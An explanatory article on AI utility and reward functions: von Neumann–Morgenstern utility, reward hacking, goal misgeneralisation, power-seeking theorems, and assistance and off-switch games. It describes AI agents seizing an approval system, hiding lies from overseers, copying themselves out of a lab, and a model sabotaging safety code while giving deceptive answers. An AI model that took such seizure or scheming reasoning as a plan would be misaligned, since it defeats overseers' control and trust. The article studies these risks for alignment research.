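# Which utility functions would lead AI agents to favour human interests, and what neuroscience can contribute

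## Utility, reward and the goals an agent learns

A utility function uses numbers to rank the outcomes or courses of events that an agent aims for. Economists have used the idea in its modern form since the 1940s to describe how people choose under uncertainty. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use it to describe AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out long series of actions with little supervision. Most simple utility functions would give a capable agent reasons to deceive people or take control from them, and alignment researchers are looking for functions that would lead it to favour human interests. Some candidates come from economics and decision theory, and others come from neuroscience, because human brains also learn from reward and people often end up caring about one another.

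Designers can rarely set an agent's utility function directly. Instead, they write a reward function, which scores what happens during training, and the agent learns to score higher. The utility function describes the goals the agent pursues once trained, which can be bad even if the reward function is sensible.

### Getting numbers out of choices

A cook making an omelette could crack one more egg into it, but the egg may be rotten. A fresh egg gives her a large omelette, a rotten one ruins it, and leaving the egg out gives her a small omelette for certain. Suppose she would be indifferent between the small omelette and a gamble with an 80% chance of the large one and a 20% chance of the ruined one. If the ruined omelette has a utility of 0 and the large one has a utility of 1, then the small one has a utility of 0.8, and she should crack the egg whenever she thinks it more than 80% likely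 to be fresh. The 0.8 comes entirely from a choice she would make, so she doesn't have to report how much she enjoys omelettes.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that this procedure works for any set of outcomes, so long as the chooser's preferences meet four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), from which the omelette comes, states them for "lotteries", meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each:

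- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: her preference between A and B stays the same when someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery C.

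Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if she had assigned a number u(x) to every outcome x and always picked the lottery with the highest expected utility, EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. The zero point and unit of this utility scale are arbitrary, just as they are when temperature is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

That freedom causes a problem when an agent serves more than one person. Two people's utilities have no common unit, so the theorem gives no way to add them up, and an agent that works for a hundred people needs another rule for weighing their utilities. The theorem also doesn't specify what anyone should value. An agent can satisfy all four conditions whether it cares only about paperclips or is devoted to helping others. Philosophers disagree about whether the numbers measure something real, such as strength of desire, or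 only summarise a pattern of choices. For an AI agent, it is usually safer to use "has a certain utility function" to mean only that the agent's choices fit that function, whatever process produces them.

### The diner and the pizzas

The usual argument for why an agent's preferences should meet the conditions is that it would otherwise waste its resources. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because each topping's number would have to be larger than the next one's, and the last larger than the first. The diner is about to get mushroom. He pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for free to onion, and then for free to mushroom. He ends up with the same slice he would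 have had without trading, and one penny less.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI built along the lines of the human brain might behave, points out in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) that the diner in this story looks foolish only if he cares which pizza he ends up with. If he has no interest in pizza and enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, he is getting what he pays for, and he can keep paying all night without making a mistake.

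The foolish diner's utility function covers final outcomes, namely which slice he ends up with and how much money he has left. The malicious diner's covers whole courses of events, so he can value two evenings differently even if they end identically. Many ordinary human preferences are like this. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to come home. The airline hasn't tricked her, even though she ends where she began with less money.

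If utility can depend on whole courses of events, however, any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does and 0 to every other history. We therefore can't predict an agent's behaviour from the fact that it maximises expected utility unless we also know what it values. In particular, we can't conclude that it will seize resources without also assuming that it cares mostly about how things stand after it has acted, and preferably long after.

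There are decent reasons to expect the premise to hold. Developers want agents that get results, so they train them on results, and an agent that wastes money going in circles scores badly. AI Impacts accepts the point about the twitching robot but still sees a force pushing agents towards goals. Byrnes also expects powerful AI systems to have preferences about the distant future. But this is a forecast about how developers will train agents, and no theorem proves it. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) makes a similar objection to the pizza argument itself, saying that "money-pump" arguments like this one depend on substantive assumptions that an agent might not satisfy. The argument for completeness, the condition that an agent can rank any two options, relies on an assumption that is likely to be false, according to the essay.

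Whether an agent ranks outcomes or whole courses of events matters in practice for human interests. Byrnes compares two aims that sound alike, "the humans will remain in control" and "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". An agent can satisfy the second by taking power today and handing it back in fifty years. Only the first aim forbids the takeover, and a ranking of final states cannot express that aim because it concerns everything that happens along the way.

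Byrnes sketches an agent that wants paperclips and scores each possible plan twice, once for how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and once for how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The agent combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks the best plan. It could still invent things and plan years ahead. It would also have a reason to keep its concern for human control, since a plan to delete that concern would get a very bad second score. Byrnes concedes that an agent that cares only about paperclips will make more of them.

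Byrnes also concedes that he does not know how the agent should apply a concept like human control in situations far from anything it learned the concept from. One reader of the essay noted that earlier formal work on agents that accept being switched off had already used utilities over whole histories, so the switch from outcomes to histories cannot be the entire solution. Another wanted him to express "the humans remain in control" mathematically for some toy world, arguing that the difficulties would show up there. That seems fair, since a phrase can be clear to every reader and still be far from a function that a machine can compute.

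### Reward, return and value

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes itself to get more reward in future. The rule that produces the reward is often a tiny part of the code, but it strongly affects what the program learns. A board-game program that gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss learns to win. If the signs are swapped, the same algorithm trains it to lose.

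Actions have delayed effects, so the program cannot simply chase the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. If γ is 0.9, and the agent gets nothing for two steps and 10 points on the third, the return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The agent cannot see its future rewards, so it learns a value function, V(s), which estimates the return to expect from a situation s. The agent has to rely on this estimate when it judges a plan it has not yet tried, because the reward comes only after it acts.

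Brains appear to have a version of each part. Some rewards are innate, which means that the genome fixes them: relief from pain is good, and so is food when one is hungry. Others are learned. A restaurant sign has no nutritional content, but a hungry person who knows the restaurant is glad to see it. To get from the first kind to the second, a learner needs a way to correct its estimates, and a standard one is the prediction error:

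δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is what the learner expected in the situation it has just left. The other two terms, the reward r and the discounted value of the new situation s′, add up to what it got. The learner raises V(s) when δ (delta) is positive, meaning that things went better than expected, and lowers it when δ is negative.

Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets a sip of juice worth 1, after which nothing further happens. Let γ be 0.9, and let the monkey correct its estimate by half the error each time. At first the tone predicts nothing to the monkey, so V(tone) = 0, and the juice produces an error of δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1. The monkey raises V(tone) to 0.5. On the next trial the juice produces an error of 0.5, and V(tone) rises to 0.75. After many trials V(tone) is close to 1 and the juice produces almost no error, because the monkey expects it. The tone still arrives without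 warning, so it now produces an error of δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the experimenter then sounds the tone but withholds the juice, the missing juice produces an error of δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, behave much like this. Wolfram Schultz recorded from them in monkeys, and in 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that their firing signals a prediction error. The neurons fire at unexpected juice, but once the animal has learned that a cue predicts juice, they fire at the cue instead, and they pause if the expected juice doesn't come. On this account dopamine carries the correction to an estimate, not the reward itself or the pleasure that popular writing associates with dopamine. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the brain "reinforcement learning" describes, partly because they disagree about what the term means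 and partly because they disagree about whether brains really maximise a discounted sum like G.

### Why the learned goal can differ from the reward

Prediction errors correct only the estimates for situations that the learner has been in. In other situations it extrapolates, perhaps wrongly, or at least in a direction that the reward function's designer did not choose.

Byrnes gives a human example in *Reward Function Design* (2025). Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts. If they took it, their brains' innate reward would be strongly positive. But they have never taken it, so no reward has raised their estimate of its value, and when they imagine the life of an addict they judge it bad. They act on that judgment because people plan using their value estimates, even when these differ from the reward they would receive. A person with an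 alcohol problem may also take disulfiram, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone. Byrnes describes this as people editing their own reward function to match their values.

Most readers will side with the person who refuses the drug. Byrnes asks them to take the position of whoever wrote the reward function, who would see an agent form a goal that its reward never specified, decline to gather the evidence that would have changed its mind, and then alter the reward to protect the goal. Any of those steps would make it very hard to predict what an AI agent will end up trying to do.

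Alignment researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent learns a goal that matched the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. In reward hacking, by contrast, the agent gets high reward in a way the designers did not want. More training can fix an ordinary mistake, because the reward arrives after the act and corrects the agent's estimate for next time. Byrnes observes that with certain plans there may be no next time. If an agent succeeds in copying itself out of the building or rewriting its own reward function, the correction comes too late.

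### Four things "human interests" can mean

An agent that favours human interests could be serving people's preferences, their welfare, their freedom, or what they approve of. In easy cases the same action serves all four, but in harder cases the agent soon has to choose between them.

A doctoral student on her third night of little sleep before a deadline tells her laboratory's computer assistant to keep her simulations running and stop mentioning the time. An assistant that serves her preferences would obey, though she might want something else if she were rested, and an assistant could be built to serve that preference instead. One that serves her welfare might lock her account until morning, because she needs sleep and has begun to make mistakes. One that protects her freedom would never lock her out. It would let her choose whether to work or sleep and make sure she could check the time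 and the true state of her results. One that seeks her approval would do whatever pleases her, so it might tell her that the results look superb even if they don't.

None of the four is obviously the right target. Preferences can rest on mistakes. An agent that aims at welfare can justify overruling people if it is confident about what is good for them. Freedom does little good for someone who uses it to wreck her health, and an agent can win approval by deceiving the person who gives it. Proposals for better utility functions tend to target one of the four, sometimes only implicitly, and can succeed on that one while doing badly on the other three. An agent that tries to learn what people want is aiming at preference, while an agent whose reward is modelled on sympathy is aiming at something closer to welfare.

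### The laboratory

The same laboratory can be used to test any of these functions. An assistant agent runs its computers, and the manager asks the agent to finish a large batch of simulations by Friday. The agent has a share of the machines, which is probably enough, and other research groups have the rest. An approval step in the software lets the manager grant, refuse or withdraw permission for what the agent does. The agent can do the job within its share, show the manager its plan and wait for approval first, or seize the machines and the approval step so that it approves its own requests and nobody can withdraw permission.

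The simplest utility function that fits the request is 1 if the simulations finish by Friday and 0 if they do not. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that doing the job as asked succeeds 90% of the time and that asking first succeeds 85% of the time, since the manager may be slow or may refuse. If the agent seizes everything and is not caught, it finishes 99% of the time. If it is caught, the manager switches it off and the job fails. The expected utility of seizing everything therefore depends on how likely the agent is to be caught.

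| Option | Weak agent (20% chance of getting away with a seizure) | Strong agent (95% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job as asked | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ask for approval first | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Seize the machines and the approval step | 0.20 | 0.94 |

The weak agent does as it is told and the strong one takes over, even though both have the same utility function. The agent breaks even when its chance of a successful takeover is about 91%. Below that threshold it behaves impeccably, however often its developers test it, so they can infer little from its good behaviour about what it would do above the threshold.

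The agent in this example has an incentive to take over, though nobody wanted it to or gave it a desire for power. An incentive is a reason to act that follows from an agent's utility function and situation, whether or not anyone intended it. Control of the machines is an instrumental goal, something an agent seeks because it helps with many other goals. Staying switched on is another, since an agent that is off can't finish any simulations. These goals help with almost any task, so the table would be much the same if the agent had a different job.

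A utility function that covers the course of events can subtract a penalty from every history in which the agent takes over the approval step. With these numbers, a penalty of 0.1 is enough to deter even an agent that is certain to get away with it, since 0.99 − 0.1 is less than 0.90. But a penalty this small works only because the job is small. If the manager had asked for as many simulations as possible, and the agent's utility rose with each one, the extra machines might be worth fifty times its own share, and a penalty of 0.1 would be too small to matter. Even for the small job, asking is never the best option, because it can only lower this agent's expected utility when the manager's answer can't tell it anything it cares about.

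Any proposed function therefore has to be judged on which of the options it favours, whether that changes as the agent grows more powerful, and whether anyone can write the function down and train an agent to have it. "Finished by Friday" does badly on the second question but rather well on the third, since a few lines of code can check whether a job has finished. "The manager stays in charge" does better on the second, because it rules out the seizure at any level of power if the agent gives it enough weight. It does badly on the third, because a reward function has to detect whether the manager is in charge, and the laboratory's software can most easily detect a record in the approval system marked "approved". In training, that record and the manager's actual consent would nearly always go together, but an agent that has seized the approval step can produce the record without the consent.

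## Agents rewarded for scores and human approval

Software can check a record of approval far more easily than it can check consent. Almost everything developers want from an agent is similarly hard to check, so they reward what they can measure. Companies that train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most of today's agents, mainly use three rewards: whether the work passes a test, how people rate it, and how another model grades it against written principles. Any proposal for a better utility function has to improve on these.

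### Tests, ratings and written principles

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote (pretraining), then trains with reinforcement learning. For coding tasks, the training software may run the model's program against a set of checks and give a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. It is cheap and needs no human judgement, but it works only for tasks whose answers a program can check.

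For other tasks developers use ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Nobody can compare millions of answers by hand, so the developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score r, and its training brings the scores as close as possible to fitting

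P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 60% of people prefer an answer that praises their business plan to one that points out its main flaw. The praise therefore scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers then train the language model to score well, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from how it answered before. Ideally, this training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If β is 0.1, a model that used to give the two answers equally often will praise the plan 98% of the time, even though only 60% of people prefer that answer.

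In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a variant in which a model, instead of a person, chooses between two answers using a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful one. These choices help train the reward model. Developers can publish their principles and revise them without recruiting new raters. But the grading model usually has no more information than a human rater would, and it makes its own mistakes, which the model in training can learn to exploit.

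In the laboratory, the test would check whether the simulations finish by Friday, the manager would rate the agent's report, and the grading model would check the agent's activity log against a principle such as "stay within your permissions". If the agent takes control of the machines and the approval step without anyone noticing, the simulations finish, the manager is pleased, and the log shows an approval for every request. Combining the three rewards adds little protection because the agent can write to every record they depend on.

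### The boat and the coin

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It rammed other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players. This is a clear case of reward hacking. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives a coding equivalent in which a program that should pass a set of tests can instead replace them with code that always reports success.

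Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level.

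OpenAI could have fixed the boat by rewarding progress along the course. The agent that missed the coin already had a correct reward, so trying to improve the reward would not have helped. Varying its training by placing the coin at random in a small percentage of levels made it miss the coin much less often. The two failures are harder to tell apart when only the finished model is available. Many people spoke of reward hacking when OpenAI's o3 model lied and cheated, but Byrnes, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, objected that the examples came from ordinary use, in which the model gets no reward. He said it would be reward hacking if o3 had got training questions right by cheating, but he did not know whether it had.

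Rewards based on approval have their own typical failure, flattery. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become strikingly eager to please. It praised poor ideas and encouraged people in their anger and their impulses. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though a few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the new reward. But the episode shows that users' short-term approval can rise while the model serves them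 worse, and that a trial measuring only approval won't detect the problem.

### Why most goals favour staying switched on

If developers can't be sure which goal an agent will learn, it would help to know what agents with very different goals have in common. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about this. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher return. The agent in this model always knows which state it is in and always follows an optimal policy.

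A small version of the laboratory has six states:

```
start → off            (stays off for good)
start → on → A, B or C (stays there for good)
```

The agent can accept being switched off, or stay on and then settle into running the manager's simulations (A), running another group's (B) or leaving the machines idle (C). Suppose the agent is patient enough that only the state it ends up in matters. Any four different numbers can be assigned as rewards to the four end states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest number in 6 of these assignments, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18, so staying on is optimal for three-quarters of these reward functions.

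The general theorem rests on the same kind of symmetry. If the options that one action leaves open include a copy of the options that another leaves open, with only the names of the states changed, then the first action is optimal for at least as many reassignments of the rewards as the second. Turner and colleagues also define a state's power, as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

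POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best return available from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot influence, and the fraction keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. "On" has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three. Staying on is therefore both the power-seeking action and the one that is usually optimal.

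The result depends on how much the agent values future rewards. When γ is 0, the agent looks only at the next state, and "off" is as likely to have the higher reward as "on". The word "most" refers to a count of possible reward functions, but developers don't choose theirs at random. They could give a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, which would make shutting down optimal without contradicting the theorem.

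Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and he has called his failure to listen when a colleague told him so a serious error. Trained agents are rarely optimal, and, as in the coin game, they may not be pursuing their reward at all. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with their own utility function. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality. They require only that a decision process be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect it from one outcome to another. In the small graph, an agent that finds the best end state only 60% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the four at random, still avoids "off" in three-quarters of cases on average.

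That average depends on the agent treating the four end states alike until the rewards favour one of them. Training can break this symmetry, for instance if developers reward the agent for accepting shutdown in every task. So the theorem is a good reason not to expect that giving an agent some other goal will also make it willing to be switched off, but a much weaker reason to think that a particular trained agent will resist.

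### Punishing the lies that come to light

Developers can also punish an agent whenever they see it lie or take something it shouldn't. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that this would eventually produce agents that act cooperatively while looking for a chance to take control. His argument concerns behaviour-based rewards, which depend only on visible actions and results. Almost all reward functions in use are of this kind, including those based on tests, ratings and written principles. The exceptions include rewards for curiosity and, in his view, human social instincts, which depend partly on what a person is thinking.

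A behaviour-based reward cannot punish a lie that leaves no visible trace. Suppose an undetected lie gains the agent 1 and a detected lie costs it 10. If p is the chance of detection, the expected reward from lying is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p

This is positive when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. It might seem enough to keep the detection rate above 9%. But detection varies from one occasion to the next, and a capable agent can learn which occasions are safe. Suppose the agent lies 100 times, half of them carelessly and half carefully, and its overseers detect 20% of the lies overall:

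| Kind of lie | Undetected | Detected | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 careless lies | 31 | 19 | 31 − 190 = −159 |
| 50 careful lies | 49 | 1 | 49 − 10 = +39 |

An agent that always lies loses 120 points and one that is always honest earns nothing, so the best policy is to tell only the careful lies. Training consistently rewards "don't lie when someone might notice" but rewards "don't lie" only some of the time, so Byrnes expects the agent's motivation to settle on the former. At first this would show only in small things, such as failing to mention an awkward result. He fears it would grow into a general liking for breaking rules when no one is watching. His main example is an AI that secretly copies itself out of its laboratory so that the copy can gather money and computing power elsewhere. The copy could use these resources to help the original AI achieve whatever it wants, whether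 that is high scores in video games or a good scientific paper.

He grants that this isn't a proof. Reinforcement learning often fails to find the most rewarding strategy, particularly in a setting as complicated as the real world. He therefore devotes much of his essay to reasons for optimism and his answers to them.

Byrnes doubts that punishing an agent for sneaky behaviour will teach it to dislike sneakiness, even if its developers set honeypots, which are traps where misbehaviour looks safe but is not. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the guards dead and the gate open, the prisoner will not sit in his cell and wait for the police. Punishment taught him which escapes fail, but he still wants to be free. Byrnes thinks an agent that falls for a honeypot similarly revises its belief about which opportunities are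 real. He recommends honeypots as a check on an agent, but not as the main way to give it good motives.

The agent might instead learn "follow the rules" because that is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody can tell". Byrnes replies that existing systems readily learn rules with exceptions. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program, can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghosts have turned blue. A preference for simplicity could decide between the two rules if the agent's experience fit both, but by this stage the agent has found that breaking the rules unobserved brings reward. Byrnes also doubts that adding more labelled examples of good and bad conduct would help. An agent that can fool the people who label the examples can also fool a network trained on their labels, and such networks behave oddly on inputs unlike their training examples.

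Readers challenged Byrnes most on how good the overseers would be. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, hopes to use reward functions that grow smarter alongside the agent, which Byrnes took to mean that AI assistants would help catch misbehaviour. Byrnes objected that the assistants would never be perfect. A reader replied that they only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, and accused him of assuming that adversaries would be flawless while the assistants would not. Byrnes rewrote the passage and conceded that good assistants might stop the agent from moving far towards scheming. He still claimed that the agent would want to escape if it were sure of success. He compared it to a child who loves climbing and says he would like to go into space. The child's parents can easily keep him out of a rocket, but they would struggle to stop him wanting to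 go.

This concession matters because a wish to escape does little harm if monitoring always keeps pace and the agent never gets the chance to act on it. But if monitoring falls behind, the agent in the laboratory crosses the threshold at which seizing control is worthwhile for it. The argument is most worrying to those who, like Byrnes, expect monitoring to fall behind.

Developers could also shorten the period over which the agent seeks reward. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer judges it to be. Earlier steps get no credit for rewards earned later, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a trick that only works several steps later. Byrnes accepts that this limits the danger but thinks it would also prevent the agent from doing the most valuable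 work. One reader argued that even ordinary training rewards only actions that succeed within a limited time, so it shouldn't produce schemes that take longer. Byrnes replied that people plan much further ahead than any reward they have received, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son's thirty-year career plan.

Companies routinely train chatbots with RLHF, and those chatbots don't plot to seize power. Byrnes attributes this to the chatbots getting most of their abilities from pretraining on human text. RLHF then adjusts the model lightly, with a limit on how far it can move. Without that limit, the model tends to produce harmless nonsense, such as one word repeated over and over. He expects the danger to grow as more of a model's abilities come from reinforcement learning, and he notes that models trained on verifiable rewards already sometimes lie and cheat. His argument is hard to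 test on current systems because he can attribute good behaviour to pretraining and bad behaviour to reinforcement learning. Companies have a commercial reason to remove obvious lying, and he expects them to succeed, but they have much less reason to remove lying that nobody notices.

### Cheating that spread

In an Anthropic experiment reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used specially written documents to teach a pretrained model several ways to cheat on programming tests. One was to end a program early with a code that the testing software treats as success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which these cheats worked.

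The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage the work in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, in about half of its responses it privately considered harmful aims and then gave a deceptively reassuring answer. RLHF on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

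So rewarding one kind of cheating can generalise into much worse behaviour, and training on approval can hide the result. However, when the researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The reward function was the same in both cases, so nobody could have predicted the difference from it alone. The difference seems to come from how the model interpreted its own cheating, perhaps because in human writing people who break rules in one place tend to break them in others. The researchers had planted knowledge of the cheats in the model and chosen tasks vulnerable to them, so the percentages don't indicate how often ordinary training goes wrong.

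An agent trained on scores may also come to care about the scoring itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives two reasons this could happen. Reward is a simple goal, and an agent that pursues it directly doesn't have to reason about how a high score would serve another goal. *Physics of RL* adds a mathematical toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail. This fits the intuition that working out what earns reward helps on every task, while a habit suited to one task fails on the next. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, concluded that August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

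### Rewards from the world

Some researchers draw the opposite lesson from the weaknesses of human ratings and want agents to depend on them less. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will soon learn mostly from their own actions over months or years, rather than mostly from human text. Silver worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They object that an expert usually rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates.

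They would ground rewards in what happens afterwards. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could be the student's exam results. People can supply some of these signals themselves. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which tells the agent more than an expert's opinion of the recipe. To let users choose the goal, Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world and puts out a single reward. In a simple form the reward would be a weighted sum,

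R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a measurement, such as steps taken, and the network chooses the weights w to suit what the user has asked for. The agent learns to raise R, and the user's reports of satisfaction or distress gradually adjust the weights.

Silver and Sutton believe this could make agents safer in some respects. People would become concerned about an agent told to make paperclips long before it used up the Earth's resources, and their concern would change its reward. They acknowledge that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that a perfect match with what people want isn't guaranteed.

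In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with much of the forecast in “The Era of Experience” but thinks the reward it proposes would be disastrous. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, a powerful agent could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and stop anyone from switching it off. If the reward depends on a Spanish exam five years away, the agent could gather money now and bribe the examiner later. Adding human feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to control the feedback, by threats if necessary. Byrnes also considers a reward that combines a hundred measurements with adjustable weights. Adjusting the weights doesn't help if every available setting rewards similar behaviour.

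Byrnes accepts that trial and error works at present. When an agent misbehaves, its developers can turn it off, change the reward and train it again, as they could with the boat. He expects this to keep producing impressive and profitable agents until one of them can foresee the correction. That agent would then plan around being corrected, as it would any other obstacle, most obviously by appearing well behaved. Silver said on a podcast that he did not claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research.

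The disagreement is about whether feedback will still affect the reward once the agent is strong enough to interfere with it. Suppose the laboratory's agent earns reward for finished simulations, and the manager's satisfaction sets how heavily complaints from other research groups count against it. If a weak agent takes too many machines, the other groups will complain to the manager, her satisfaction will fall, and complaints will count more heavily. A strong agent can take the machines and keep the complaints from reaching the manager, who then reports that she is satisfied. Byrnes thinks a reward function that would make such an agent care about people probably exists, since human brains have something like it, but he says that nobody, including him, yet knows how to write one.

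## An agent that is unsure what people want

Designers can make a person's utility function the agent's goal but leave the agent unsure what that function is, instead of rewarding it based on tests, ratings or measurements. The agent then has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction, because it can learn about its goal from each of these.

### A goal that only the human knows

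Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game with two players, a human and a robot. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states s, and a set of actions for each player;
- the probability that each pair of actions leads from one state to another;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive and which depends on a parameter θ (theta);
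- a prior, meaning the probabilities of each starting state and each value of θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ.

Only the human observes θ, which can stand for anything that determines what she wants, such as how much she prefers one product to another. Both players try to maximise the same expected return, so they share a utility function that only she knows.

The idea grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out which reward would explain her behaviour. A robot that adopted that reward as its own would watch people make coffee and learn to seek coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot has a fixed goal, which is for the human to do well by her own standards, and it learns what those standards are.

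The human in this game also has a reason to teach the robot. Suppose she needs office supplies, and a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Let θ be 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she simply follows her preference and makes two paperclips, a robot that began with every θ equally likely would estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.84. If she makes one of each to show that her preference is slight, the robot makes 50 of each and the total value is 51. Making one of each lowers the value of her own items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

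This works only if the human knows how the robot will interpret her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that either player can calculate the robot's beliefs, because both know the prior. Real users can't work out an agent's beliefs this way.

### What permission is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell her the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

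A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0) in every case. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than the average of U or less than 0:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the two alternatives. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

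Suppose the agent in the laboratory could free some machines by ending another group's job, which looks abandoned. Ending the job is worth +10 to the manager if it is abandoned and −20 if the group still needs it, and the agent puts the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. The expected value of ending the job at once is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and leaving the job alone is worth 0. Asking the manager, who knows about the job, is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the agent would then end the job only if it is abandoned.

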